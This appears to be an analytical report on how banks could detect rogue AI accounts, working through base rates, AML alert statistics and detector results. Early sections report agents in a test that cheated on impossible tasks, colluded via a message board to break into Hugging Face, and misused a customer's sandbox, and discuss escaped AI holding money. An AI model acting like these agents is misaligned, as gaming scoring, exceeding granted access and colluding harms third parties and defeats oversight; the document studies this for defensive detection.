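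About 700 of the 1,200 agents helped break into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, and money had little to do with it. Agents also used a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer had deployed on the cloud platform Modal, to reach the internet more easily. An AI that gets computing power this way has less need for a payment account.

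A bank would be looking for an even narrower group, AI systems that hold money for their own ends. Neither the investigation of the Hugging Face attack nor the October bank reports confirm such a case.

Getting and keeping money is harder than cheating. The system has to get the money, pass the provider's checks, and keep running after its operators would have shut it down. The agents in the July incident did not manage the last step. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. A rogue account that lasted for months would need a system that outlived its assigned task or restarted each time with access to the same money.

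The threat models described earlier do not determine the number of rogue accounts either. The prediction in *The AI Risk Spectrum* about which copies would survive is consistent with a handful of accounts or with thousands. The uncontrolled system in *Superintelligence Strategy* could spread its stolen cryptocurrency over many wallets. Ling and colleagues describe an ordinary operator that funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to a wallet that the same operator ran. A misaligned AI could do the same, so one escaped system might run one rogue account or several hundred.

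### A grid of base rates

Because both numbers are so uncertain, a bank can at best work through a range of values. The table gives the base rate for 1, 10 and 1,000 rogue accounts in networks of three sizes. The percentage in each cell is the precision of a detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

| Rogue accounts | 1 million agent accounts | 10 million | 100 million |
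|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million: 7.4% | 1 in 10 million: 0.8% | 1 in 100 million: 0.08% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000: 44% | 1 in 1 million: 7.4% | 1 in 10 million: 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000: 99% | 1 in 10,000: 89% | 1 in 100,000: 44% |

The accounts that the same detector flags could be nearly all rogue or nearly all legitimate, depending on numbers that nobody knows. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is a hundred times worse, precision would range from 44% in the bottom left corner to 0.0008% in the top right. The percentages in the row for a single rogue account are averages over many sweeps, because in any one sweep the detector either flags that account or misses it.

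Cells with the same base rate have the same precision, but larger networks produce more false alerts to review. One rogue account among a million and 10 among 10 million both give a precision of 7.4%, with about 10 false alerts in the smaller network and 100 in the larger one.

Across each row, the number of legitimate agents grows while the number of rogue accounts stays the same. The odds that an alert is real fall tenfold with each step. Precision also falls about tenfold when it is low, as from 7.4% to 0.8% in the middle row, but much less when it is high. With 1,000 rogue accounts, for example, growth from 1 million to 10 million agent accounts lowers precision only from 99% to 89%.

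That growth could come quickly. Han Xinyi, the chief executive of Alipay's owner Ant Group, forecast "explosive growth" in agents' purchases within 6 to 12 months, according to Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026). His company profits from that growth, so the forecast is weak evidence. But even if the growth took several years, a detector that produced a tolerable number of false alerts at launch could eventually produce more than reviewers can handle, even with the same false-positive rate.

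Whether precision would fall depends on where rogue accounts come from. If they come from a few systems that escape from AI companies' laboratories, more shopping assistants would add false alarms without adding rogue accounts, so precision would fall. If a small, fixed share of customers' agents goes wrong, ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many rogue accounts. Precision would stay the same, but reviewers would have ten times as many true and false alerts to check. No evidence yet shows which is closer to the truth.

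### Copies that go wrong together

Each cell in the grid uses a fixed number of rogue accounts. The real number could be zero for years and then jump to several hundred, because many agents are copies of the same model. Copies have the same learned parameters, so a situation that makes one misbehave is likely to affect others too. If a faulty update reached a million accounts on the same day, the failures would be correlated.

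The Hugging Face incident shows how fast this can happen. On 8 July OpenAI began tests that launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. It had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents through a shared store of software packages, and one agent set up a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. On 11 July agents found a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

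This is strong evidence of correlated behaviour, with some limits. The 90% applies only to agents already using the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it. The agents also had much in common besides their models, since many faced impossible tasks and the same scoring system, and they could persuade one another directly. Agents that run errands for separate bank customers would have less reason to cooperate and fewer ways to find each other. However, OpenAI had meant its agents to be isolated too, and at least two different models took part, so mixing models would not necessarily prevent a cluster. None of this was rogue commerce, and it gives no estimate of how often agents would cooperate to obtain money.

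Clustering would change the number of rogue accounts in a typical year of the reference case, even if the average stayed the same. Suppose the network averages 10 rogue accounts a year. If accounts went rogue independently, about 96% of years would have between 4 and 16, and about one year in 22,000 would have none. Suppose instead that a model goes badly wrong once in 50 years, on average, and produces 500 rogue accounts when it does. The average is still 10 a year, but 98% of years have none.

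With one sweep a year and the detector from the grid, a typical year would produce about 100 alerts, all of them false. The year of the failure would produce about 400 true alerts and 100 false ones, for a precision of 80%. Precision over the whole 50 years would average 7.4%, the same as in the reference case, although no single year would be close to that. Reviewers who had seen only false alerts for decades would need to notice that most of this year's were true.

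Recall would be less predictable too. If 500 copies behave almost identically, a detector will tend to catch most of them or hardly any. An average recall of 80% could then mean that it catches all 500 accounts in four out of five incidents and none in the other.

Legitimate agents can also change together. Ling and colleagues found that on Base, three wallets that had made 27 million payments to themselves stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025, and that 70% of the wallets paying one large operator made their first payment on the same day. Suppose a developer updates a shopping assistant that runs a million of the network's accounts, and the new version splits large purchases into small payments. If the detector flagged 1% of those accounts, the network would get 10,000 false alerts in one sweep instead of the usual 100. Reviewers could not tell from the number of alerts alone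 whether the update was harmless or a model had gone wrong.

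## How many alerts banks review for each real case

Banks already review millions of alerts a year, most of which lead to no further action. Their figures show how low a precision institutions accept when the law requires them to look for crime. But the figures are hard to interpret because a bank rarely learns whether a customer it flagged was a criminal.

### From alerts to reports

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) surveyed 19 US banks, each with about $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one SAR for every 25 alerts (4%). These 19 banks probably file most US bank SARs, since all US banks together filed just over 975,000 in 2018, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

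Some of the 19 banks also recorded when law enforcement contacted them about a SAR. At those banks, a median of 4% of SARs led to such a follow-up. Since 4% of alerts led to a SAR, this works out to 0.16% of alerts, or one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

Multiplying the two 4% figures gives only a rough estimate, because the first is calculated from the banks' combined totals, while the second is a median, which gives a small bank the same weight as a large one. Suppose one bank files 10,000 SARs and investigators follow up 10% of them, while two others file 1,000 each, with follow-up rates of 4% and 2%. The median rate is 4%, but investigators followed up 8.8% of all the SARs. At 25 alerts per SAR, that is about 280 alerts per follow-up, compared with 625 using the median.

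One SAR may also cover several alerts on the same customer, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report. And a bank can count only the follow-ups it hears about. It has no record of an investigator who reads a SAR but never calls, and if the call comes three years later, the bank counts the follow-up in a different year from the SAR.

The survey's figures on high-risk customers allow a rough check on the follow-up rate for SARs. The banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. A median of roughly 6% of them were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of a follow-up. That works out to a follow-up for about 5% of reported customers, close to the 4% for SARs. The check is weak because both rates come from the same banks.

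Structuring means splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. At the banks that sorted their alerts by type, it accounted for 18% of alerts, and 3,545 structuring SARs drew a follow-up. Even if those banks had handled all 16 million alerts, they would have reviewed at most about 810 structuring alerts per follow-up.

The survey is old, and the Bank Policy Institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter reporting duties, so it benefits from figures that make the system look wasteful. But the numbers of alerts and SARs are simple totals, and GAO, an official source with no such interest, found a much worse ratio at one of the 11 banks whose 2018 compliance costs it studied. That year the bank, a community bank with just over $500 million in assets, reviewed about 7,000 alerts, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, or about one SAR for every 780 alerts.

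That bank ruled out nearly all its alerts at the first review. About one alert in 117 became an investigation, and one investigation in seven ended in a SAR. With only nine SARs in total, a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

### Newer figures and other countries

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, counts the reports but not the alerts behind them. Recent accounts from Europe suggest that false alerts are still a problem. EY (2025), a consultancy, surveyed Nordic banks and found that high false-positive rates "continue to pose a challenge". The banks expected alert numbers to rise over the next two years. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) attributes many false positives to fixed rules and recommends machine learning for the more complex risks. Neither source can show whether US banks still review 25 alerts per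 SAR.

The ratio also depends heavily on the kind of business. In an older survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East, India and Africa (EY, 2018), about 14% of alerts in retail banking ended in a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets. A retail analyst would therefore review about 7 alerts per SAR and a markets analyst about 500. The banks generally thought fixed rules were largely ineffective for markets. A bank that screens AI agents might have the same trouble if many of the agents trade all day.

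Comparing countries is harder still, because banks in different countries report different things. Dutch banks report "unusual" activity and will switch to reporting "suspicious" activity in July 2027 under new EU rules. If "unusual" is the easier test to meet, the same alerts would produce more reports in the Netherlands than in the United States, and the Dutch system would look more precise without being any better at finding criminals.

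### Searching for names on a list

Banks also screen for people and companies under sanctions, who are about as rare as the rogue accounts in the reference case. The Bank Policy Institute reports that when the 19 banks screened wire transfers and accounts against the US Treasury's sanctions list, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or 1 in 2.5 million. Some banks found no true customer matches.

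The wording suggests this figure is a share of all the wires and accounts screened. If so, it mainly shows how rare the targets are and is not comparable to the 4% of money-laundering alerts that lead to a SAR. The precision of sanctions alerts would depend on how many alerts the screening raised. If the software flagged one wire or account in 1,000, analysts would review 2,500 alerts per true match. If it flagged one in 10,000, they would review 250.

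Searching for something this rare is feasible because the bank has a list of names. False alerts usually occur because a customer's name resembles one on the list, and an analyst can often resolve them by checking a second fact. Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026), from a consultancy, gives the example of a New York customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person. The software scores the names as a 100% match, but a date and place of birth can show that they belong to different people. An analyst reviewing an AI agent has no such fact to check, because the bank cannot see what the customer told the agent to do.

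A list also lets a bank measure recall. AML Analytics, which sells tests of screening software, describes running all of the roughly 22,000 names on the US list through a bank's system. A score of 99% would mean the system might have missed 220 names. A payment network can't run this test for rogue accounts because it has no list of them, so if it found 8 out of 10, it wouldn't know that it had missed 2.

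US law enforcement searches for suspects in a similar way. It can send names through FinCEN to thousands of financial institutions, which must search their records and report any matches. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), agencies asked about 6,883 subjects this way in the year to September 2025 and got 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. If an AI company found that one of its models had escaped and knew a wallet the model had used, banks could search for that wallet in much the same way.

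Sanctions lists work less well against someone who acts through others. Davies notes that secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for doing business with sanctioned parties, require banks to look for hidden relationships that name-matching will miss. A rogue AI that nobody had reported would be even harder to find, because there would be no listed party to connect it to.

### What happens to the reports

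FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which institutions must file even when nothing looks suspicious. Casinos, money-transfer companies and other businesses file SARs too, so the 4.8 million is not directly comparable with the 640,000 from the 19 banks.

Terrorism is probably the closest match in FinCEN's figures to the search for rogue accounts, because so few people are involved. In fiscal 2025, 279 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme appeared in 636 SARs, or about one SAR in 7,500. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so that is about one subject per million, although some of the subjects may live abroad.

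The FBI may have been investigating some of the people in those 636 SARs before the banks filed them, so the reports did not necessarily identify new suspects. The banks may also have reported odd transfers without suspecting terrorism, and a person under investigation is not necessarily a terrorist. Most of the other 4.8 million SARs concerned other crimes, so they were not failed attempts to find terrorists.

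The FBI's figures also give a rough idea of how often bank reports touch the cases that matter.

| FBI programme | Subjects named in SARs | SARs | Active investigations linked to SARs or cash reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Organised crime and drugs | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Transnational organised crime and foreign terrorist organisations | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
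| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

Terrorism has the lowest share of linked investigations, possibly because an attack can cost little and involve few unusual payments, whereas drug trafficking produces large amounts of cash. Together, the five programmes account for about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, but other FBI programmes and other agencies also use SARs.

The criminal investigation unit of the IRS, the US tax authority, publishes data on how many of its investigations began with a report, which the FBI figures don't show. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of the unit's new investigations in fiscal 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR. The unit opened 2,792 investigations that year, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so about 327 began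 with a filing, including about 292 that began with a SAR. FinCEN received about 16,400 SARs for each investigation that began with one.

Investigators used the filings far more often once a case was open. In 88.6% of the new investigations, at least one filing concerned the main subject.

### The dispute over 275 investigations

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares 28.7 million reports of all kinds with the about 275 IRS investigations they led to. He uses these figures to argue that the Bank Secrecy Act does not work and that Congress should end it.

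Anthony's figure of 275 investigations is a little too low to compare with all reports, most of which are routine cash reports, because it counts only investigations that began with a SAR. He also did not have the IRS's total for 2025, so he estimated 2,631 investigations from earlier years, then multiplied that by 11.7% and by 89.3% to get 275. He describes the 11.7% as the share of investigations that SARs started, but it covers every kind of filing. Using the actual total and including all filings gives about 327, or one investigation per 88,000 reports instead of one per 104,000, which hardly affects his argument.

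A bigger weakness is that the count covers only one agency. FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI investigations began with a report, only that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports. Anthony calculates that if a report had prompted every one of those arrests, the success rate would be 0.02%. But this rate counts a report as a success only if it led to an arrest, and it still leaves out local police and other federal agencies.

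FinCEN defends the value of the reports by pointing to how much investigators use them. Users searched its data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, and 86% said it had been useful in opening a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that response rates were below 80% and that it did not check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% of recipients answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022. People who find the database useless have less reason to respond, so the surveys may overstate how useful it is.

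GAO's own survey is better evidence. GAO contacted 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, and about 57% responded. It estimated that 72% of those who carried out investigations between 2015 and 2018 used Bank Secrecy Act reports in them, and that 59% of those who started a criminal investigation used the reports in doing so. FinCEN also said in 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs, and FBI officials told GAO that the bureau searches every one electronically. If those statements are accurate, the banks' 4% follow-up rate greatly understates how many SARs investigators look at, though looking at a report doesn't mean acting on it.

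Among users, 86% said that the data helped open cases, while 11.7% of IRS cases began with a filing. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of people and the second a share of cases, though Anthony sees a conflict between them. An agent who opened 20 investigations, one of them from a SAR, would count towards the 86%, even though only 5% of that agent's cases began with one.

The available data are not enough to determine how much the reports achieve. GAO found in 2024 that there were no complete, government-wide figures on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. Some of the critics' evidence also overlaps, since the Cato Institute's earlier paper, *Measuring Effectiveness and Accountability*, relies on the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

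Anthony distinguishes between reports that start a case and reports that help with an existing one. He argues that if reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, the police could get the same information with a warrant. Tax investigators often have a suspect already and use SARs to find the suspect's bank accounts. The distinction is especially important for rogue AI accounts because a bank looking for them would usually have no suspect, and its alerts would have to start the case. The 292 IRS investigations that began with a SAR are therefore a closer comparison than the 63.9 million searches.

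### What closed alerts and unused reports prove

An alert that an analyst closes may still have pointed to a real case. The Dutch Banking Association writes that there is "no gold standard" for labelling alerts as right or wrong. A bank can count an alert as true when it is escalated internally, when a report is filed, or when the customer's account is closed, and the association says the later steps are not necessarily more accurate than the earlier ones.

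A SAR does not prove guilt either. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel told a House subcommittee that banks file too many SARs because they face penalties for leaving something out. He complained that banks must report a customer whenever they cannot work out the lawful purpose of a transaction. Court speaks for banks that want fewer obligations, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Still, a bank may have been right to file a SAR that no investigator follows up. The police may lack the staff, or may need the report only when the same name comes up years later.

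These errors can make the true precision lower or higher than the share of alerts that lead to SARs. Suppose 1,000 alerts lead to 40 SARs, and half the SARs describe real crimes. If the analysts also wrongly closed 1% of the other 960 alerts, about 30 of the 1,000 were real, and precision was 3%. If they wrongly closed 5%, about 68 were real, and precision was nearly 7%. Nobody has checked enough closed alerts across these banks to say which figure is closer to the truth.

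### The same ratios in the reference case

To match the banks' 4%, the reference case could have at most 192 false alerts alongside its 8 true ones. That requires a false-positive rate of about 1.9 in 100,000, or one false alert for every 52,000 legitimate accounts. The table shows the same calculation for the other ratios.

| Bank figure | What counts as a hit | Alerts per hit | Matching false-positive rate in the reference case |
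|---|---|---:|---:|
| EY, retail banking | SAR | 7 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Bank Policy Institute | SAR | 25 | 1 in 52,000 |
| EY, financial markets | SAR | 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Bank Policy Institute | Follow-up by law enforcement | 625 | 1 in 2,000 |
| GAO, one community bank | SAR | 780 | 1 in 1,600 |

A detector that flagged one legitimate account in 1,000 would produce about 1,250 alerts per rogue account. That is twice as many as the banks reviewed per follow-up, and 60% more than the community bank reviewed per suspicious activity report (SAR). The network's ratio would be bad, but not far outside what banks have handled.

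The comparison is biased in the banks' favor, however, because a SAR records only a suspicion. If its analysts reported one in 25 flagged agents as suspicious, the network could reach 4% by the same standard without finding any rogue accounts. An agent that moves money at odd hours for no obvious reason would often count as suspicious. A fair comparison would need the share of banks' alerts that uncovered confirmed crimes, which these figures do not include.

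The 4% does not show that the banks' detectors are accurate enough for the reference case, either. The survey's counts do not include the number of customers screened, so they give no false-positive rate. The banks' targets are also far more common than rogue accounts are in the reference case. About 6% of the high-risk customers in the survey were the subject of a SAR in one year. If all those SARs were right, the base rate in that group was at least 60,000 times that of the reference case.

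A large bank could handle the alerts from a single sweep. The 19 banks surveyed reviewed an average of about 840,000 alerts each in 2017, or 2,300 a day, so the 10,008 alerts in the reference case would take such a bank little more than four days. Daily sweeps with independent errors would produce about 3.65 million alerts a year, more than four times the average bank's total. Reviewers would also have much less to find. The average bank filed about 34,000 SARs in 2017, while the network has only 10 rogue accounts.

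## What current detectors achieve, and what that gives at one in a million

The banks' alert figures give no false-positive rate, but a simulation can supply one because its builders know which accounts are criminal. One example is Project Hertha, an experiment by the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub, which tests new technology for central banks.

### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, published in 2025, describes a simulated year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. The team used AI models trained on anonymised bank records to create realistic customers and spread them over eight artificial banks. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of 10 types. In the detectors' training data, 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

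Each detector scored the accounts and flagged the 1% with the highest scores. A detector using only the banks' own customer data found 44% of the illicit accounts.

Suppose that 1% of the accounts in the test were illicit too. Out of every 10,000 accounts, 100 are illicit and the detector flags 100. It finds 44 of the 100 illicit accounts, so the other 56 flags are on legitimate ones. The false-positive rate is 56 out of 9,900 legitimate accounts, or about 0.57%, and the likelihood ratio is 44% divided by 0.57%, or about 78.

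At a base rate of one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 78 gives about 12,900 false alerts for each rogue account found. One sweep of the reference case would flag four or five of the 10 rogue accounts and about 57,000 innocent ones. The detector's precision would fall from 44% in the simulation to 0.008%.

The project also tested what a payment system could detect using only each payment's time, amount and purpose, and coded identifiers for the two accounts. In a third test, the banks used the payment system's risk scores as an extra input to their own detectors. The table shows the same calculation for all three tests.

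| Data available to the detector | Illicit accounts found | Likelihood ratio | False alerts per rogue account at one in a million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment system only | 39% | 63 | 15,800 |
| Banks only | 44% | 78 | 12,900 |
| Banks plus payment system scores | 49% | 95 | 10,500 |

Sharing scores helps, but it removes less than a fifth of the false alerts per rogue account.

These figures depend on the 1% share, which BIS states only for the training data. Results from some of the weaker detectors support it. If a detector flags as many accounts as there are illicit ones, the fraction of illicit accounts it finds equals its precision. These detectors found 5% to 8% of the illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of their flags were false, as a 1% share would predict.

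Another result fits the table less well. BIS equates 500 accounts with the top 0.2%, so the test seems to have covered about 250,000 accounts. At its loosest setting, the payment system's detector found 51% of illicit accounts with a precision of 27%. If the detector flagged 10,000 accounts at that setting, the highest number on BIS's graph, then about 2% of the test accounts were illicit. In that case, the banks' detector would have been several times better than the table suggests.

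Either share is typical of research data. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2026) tested a money-laundering detector on five datasets, in which between 0.46% and 5.24% of the test cases were illicit. The share was 1.31% in the one dataset of real interbank payments. Even the lowest share is 4,600 times the base rate in the reference case.

Lim and colleagues count both accounts in any flagged transaction as illicit, so some of these accounts may be innocent. In one of their simulated datasets, 0.03% of transactions were illicit, but those transactions involved 1.14% of accounts.

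### How much a stricter threshold would help

A bank that flagged fewer than 1% of accounts would get better precision, but we can't calculate how much better from recall and the false-positive rate at one threshold. The improvement depends on which legitimate accounts score highest. If most of the wrongly flagged accounts scored just above the threshold, raising it slightly would clear them and miss few additional criminals. If they scored as high as the worst criminals, raising the threshold would remove the same proportion of both groups, and the likelihood ratio would stay the same.

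BIS gives a second threshold for the payment system's detector. When it flagged only the 500 highest-scoring accounts, just 5% of them were legitimate. With 2,500 illicit accounts among 250,000, the two thresholds compare as follows:

| Accounts flagged | Illicit | Legitimate | Likelihood ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,500 (top 1%) | 975 | 1,525 | 63 |
| 500 (top 0.2%) | 475 | 25 | about 1,900 |

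The stricter threshold removed half of the true alerts and 98% of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio rose about thirtyfold. At one in a million, there would be about 530 false alerts per rogue account instead of 15,800, but the detector would find only about two of the 10 rogue accounts.

For half of its alerts to be real at a base rate of one in a million, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of about a million. BIS's figures can't show whether an even stricter threshold would get closer. The top 500 accounts included 25 legitimate ones, but BIS does not say where they ranked. A slightly higher threshold would have removed every false alert in the test if they were all near the bottom, but if a few were at the very top, no threshold would have removed them without also removing the criminals. In addition, 250,000 accounts are too few to include many of the one-in-a-million oddities that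 would cause false alerts in a network of 10 million.

Real customers are probably odder than simulated ones. Hertha's data has no business accounts, such as a restaurant that deposits cash every night or an importer that pays dozens of foreign suppliers. Legitimate accounts like these could easily get very high scores.

### Crimes that the detector has not seen

Hertha's best detectors learned from past accounts labelled as illicit or legitimate. A bank has no confirmed rogue AI accounts to train a detector on, so the results for unfamiliar crimes are more relevant than the averages.

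The team left three of the 10 types of scheme out of the training data. The banks' detector found 52% of the illicit accounts in the familiar types but 33% in the unfamiliar ones. If its false-positive rate stayed at 0.57% and it also found 33% of rogue accounts, then at one rogue account in a million it would raise about 17,000 false alerts for each rogue account it found. Adding the payment system's scores raised the share of illicit accounts found in the unfamiliar types from 33% to 41%.

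Even 33% may be optimistic for rogue AI. The unfamiliar schemes shared features with the familiar ones, such as large cash deposits, rapid movement of funds and dealings with risky countries, so a detector trained on some money launderers could recognise others. An AI system that earned small sums online and spent them on servers might have none of these.

The results also varied widely between types of scheme. BIS summarises performance over all thresholds with a score called average precision, where 100% is perfect. The scores ranged from about 1% for the hardest type to about 90% for the easiest. If rogue accounts behaved like the hardest type, a bank could infer very little about its chances from the overall figure of 44%.

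The alternative is an unsupervised detector, which has no labelled examples and looks for unusual accounts. Hertha's unsupervised detector used the payment system's data and found 6% of illicit accounts, while the one trained on labelled examples found 39%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found 1% of the illicit ones, so the unsupervised detector was only about six times better than chance. If one account in a million were rogue, it would give about 158,000 false alerts per rogue account. BIS explains that such a detector flags any rare pattern, and most rare patterns are innocent.

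More advanced models helped with unfamiliar schemes. For the payment system, a deep learning model, which learns patterns from the raw transactions, raised average precision on those schemes from 10% to 23%, but it also trained on labelled money launderers.

BIS suggests several ways for a payment system to get its first examples, including expert-designed simulations and intelligence from law enforcement. A bank could simulate rogue AI accounts in the same way, but its detector would learn the designers' guesses about how such an account behaves.

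Labels from real banks have a different problem, which is that they record an account as legitimate if the bank's old system never flagged it. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which simulates German retail payments, deliberately reproduces this. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers and its old system caught 20 of them. A new detector flags 50 of the 100, including 18 of those 20. Measured against the bank's labels, its recall is 90%, although its true recall is 50%. The other 32 launderers it flagged count as false positives, so its false-positive rate also looks higher than it is.

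The bank would have no accounts labeled as rogue AI, so if its detector flagged a real one, the flag would count as a false alarm until a reviewer found otherwise.

### What banks gained from AI monitoring

Some banks have published results from real customers that compare a new system with an old one. The results do not include a false-positive rate, but they indicate how much detectors can improve.

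HSBC developed an AI monitoring system with Google to replace its fixed rules. May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, says that the system reduced alerts by 60% while identifying about twice as much suspicious activity in commercial banking and nearly four times as much in retail banking. May was then in charge of financial crime for HSBC's commercial and investment banking.

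If 40 of 1,000 alerts used to be worth pursuing, the new system would raise 400 alerts, of which 80 to 160 would be worth pursuing. Precision would rise from 4% to between 20% and 40%, a five- to tenfold increase.

HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* describes the reduction slightly differently, as 60% fewer "false positive cases" rather than 60% fewer alerts. On that reading, precision in the example would rise to between 17% and 29%. The two readings give similar results because most of the original alerts were false.

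May's figures compare the 12 months after the launch with the 12 months before it, allowing for seasonal changes and leaving out the first month's data. The comparison is reasonable, but crime and HSBC's customers may also have changed between the two years. "Suspicious activity" also depends on the judgment of HSBC's staff, so the figures do not measure how many more criminals the bank caught.

HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, presents case studies of four unnamed banks. One, a "global bank" that reduced false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, is almost certainly HSBC. The figures match HSBC's, the bank built its system with a cloud provider, as HSBC did, and both HKMA and HSBC call the system Dynamic Risk Assessment. The case study therefore does not independently confirm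 HSBC's claim.

A digital bank in the same publication looked for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, by comparing the photos customers submitted when they opened accounts or confirmed their identity. Some photos showed the same stranger in several customers' records. In one case, details such as matching furniture or the same moving vehicle linked more than 200 accounts. The bank's detection of mule accounts rose by 30%, and its transaction alerts fell by 25%, largely because it turned mules away before they could make any payments. Even if both changes applied to the same alerts, precision would rise by a factor of only about 1.7. Comparing photos also wouldn't catch an AI agent that uses an existing customer's login, because the agent would never have to submit one.

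A third bank was looking for mules and shell companies among its business customers. A machine learning model rated 42% of customers as high risk, whom the old rules had rated medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation, and "40% of these customers" then lost their accounts. The bank therefore removed 28% of the re-rated customers if the quoted figure refers only to those it escalated, or 40% if it refers to all of them.

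That is a high hit rate, but it comes from a group with many bad customers. If the 42% is a share of everyone the model screened, the bank removed at least 12% of those screened, which is more than 100,000 times the base rate in the reference case. Flagging 42% of accounts in the reference case would produce 4.2 million alerts. HKMA chose these cases to encourage banks to adopt AI, so the cases probably show better results than most banks would get.

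The next table shows how much the likelihood ratios of two of Hertha's detectors would have to rise to reach a precision of 4% or 50% at a base rate of one in a million. The 4% target is the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report at large US banks in 2017.

| Starting point | Increase needed for 4% | Increase needed for 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banks' data, top 1% flagged | 540 times | 12,900 times |
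| Payment system's data, top 0.2% flagged | 22 times | 530 times |

HSBC's gain of five to ten times would be too small in every case. From the first starting point, a bank would need nearly three tenfold gains in a row to reach 4%, and more than four to reach 50%. The stricter detector would get near 4% with a gain of about twentyfold, but it would still miss eight of the 10 rogue accounts unless its recall improved too.

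HSBC's gain may be difficult to repeat. HSBC was replacing fixed rules, whereas Hertha's detectors already use machine learning, so they may already include much of the easy improvement.

### When the customers are AI agents

All these results come from human customers or simulations of them. A detector's false-positive rate could be very different for AI agents, because many signs of crime in a human's account are normal in an agent's.

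Suppose that 1% of human customers and 95% of criminals fill in forms at machine speed. The likelihood ratio for distinguishing criminals from human customers by this sign is 95. If 95% of both legitimate and rogue agents fill in forms at machine speed, the ratio among agents is 1, and the sign doesn't help identify the rogue ones.

Mouse movements have the same limitation. Akamai, an internet security company, found that agents move the mouse directly from one point to the next, often with pauses of two to three seconds while the model generates its next action. Its detector sometimes mistook people for agents when they opened a page, clicked one link and left. These signs can help a bank find agents among humans, but a legitimate agent and a rogue one running on the same software would probably move the mouse the same way.

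Account histories could mislead a detector too. Lim and colleagues built one that uses the time of day, the gap since the last payment, the share of new payees and how quickly money leaves after it arrives. A legitimate agent that pays many new sellers at night could look suspicious on all four measures.

The clearest published figures come from Arkose Labs, a company that sells fraud and bot detection. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) describes the company's report on logins, registrations, checkouts and other protected steps on its customers' websites from July to September 2026. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by a personal agent called Instinct and 24.9% of sessions by Meta's Muse as medium or high risk, but linked none of either agent's sessions to an attack. In a headline on its website, Arkose described nearly 97% of Instinct's sessions as "Presented as Adversarial".

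Instinct scores so badly because it moves between home and mobile networks and keeps changing its device fingerprint, the technical details by which a website recognises a device. Attackers do the same to avoid recognition. Arkose Labs said in a June 2026 release that 74% of hostile sessions fake some details of their browser.

If all those sessions were legitimate, Arkose's false-positive rate at that risk level was 96.8% for Instinct and 24.9% for Muse. Even if Arkose flagged every rogue account, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.03 among Instinct's users and 4 among Muse's.

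The rates for human users seem to be much lower. Large companies wrongly flag up to 3.3% of legitimate users, according to a report cited by PYMNTS. GitLab, a software platform, screens new users with Arkose's product. Its guide *Arkose Protect* says the product should normally rate fewer than 10% of them as high risk. Neither figure is directly comparable with those for Instinct and Muse, because the 3.3% comes from other companies' systems, and GitLab's figure leaves out medium-risk users but includes some real attackers.

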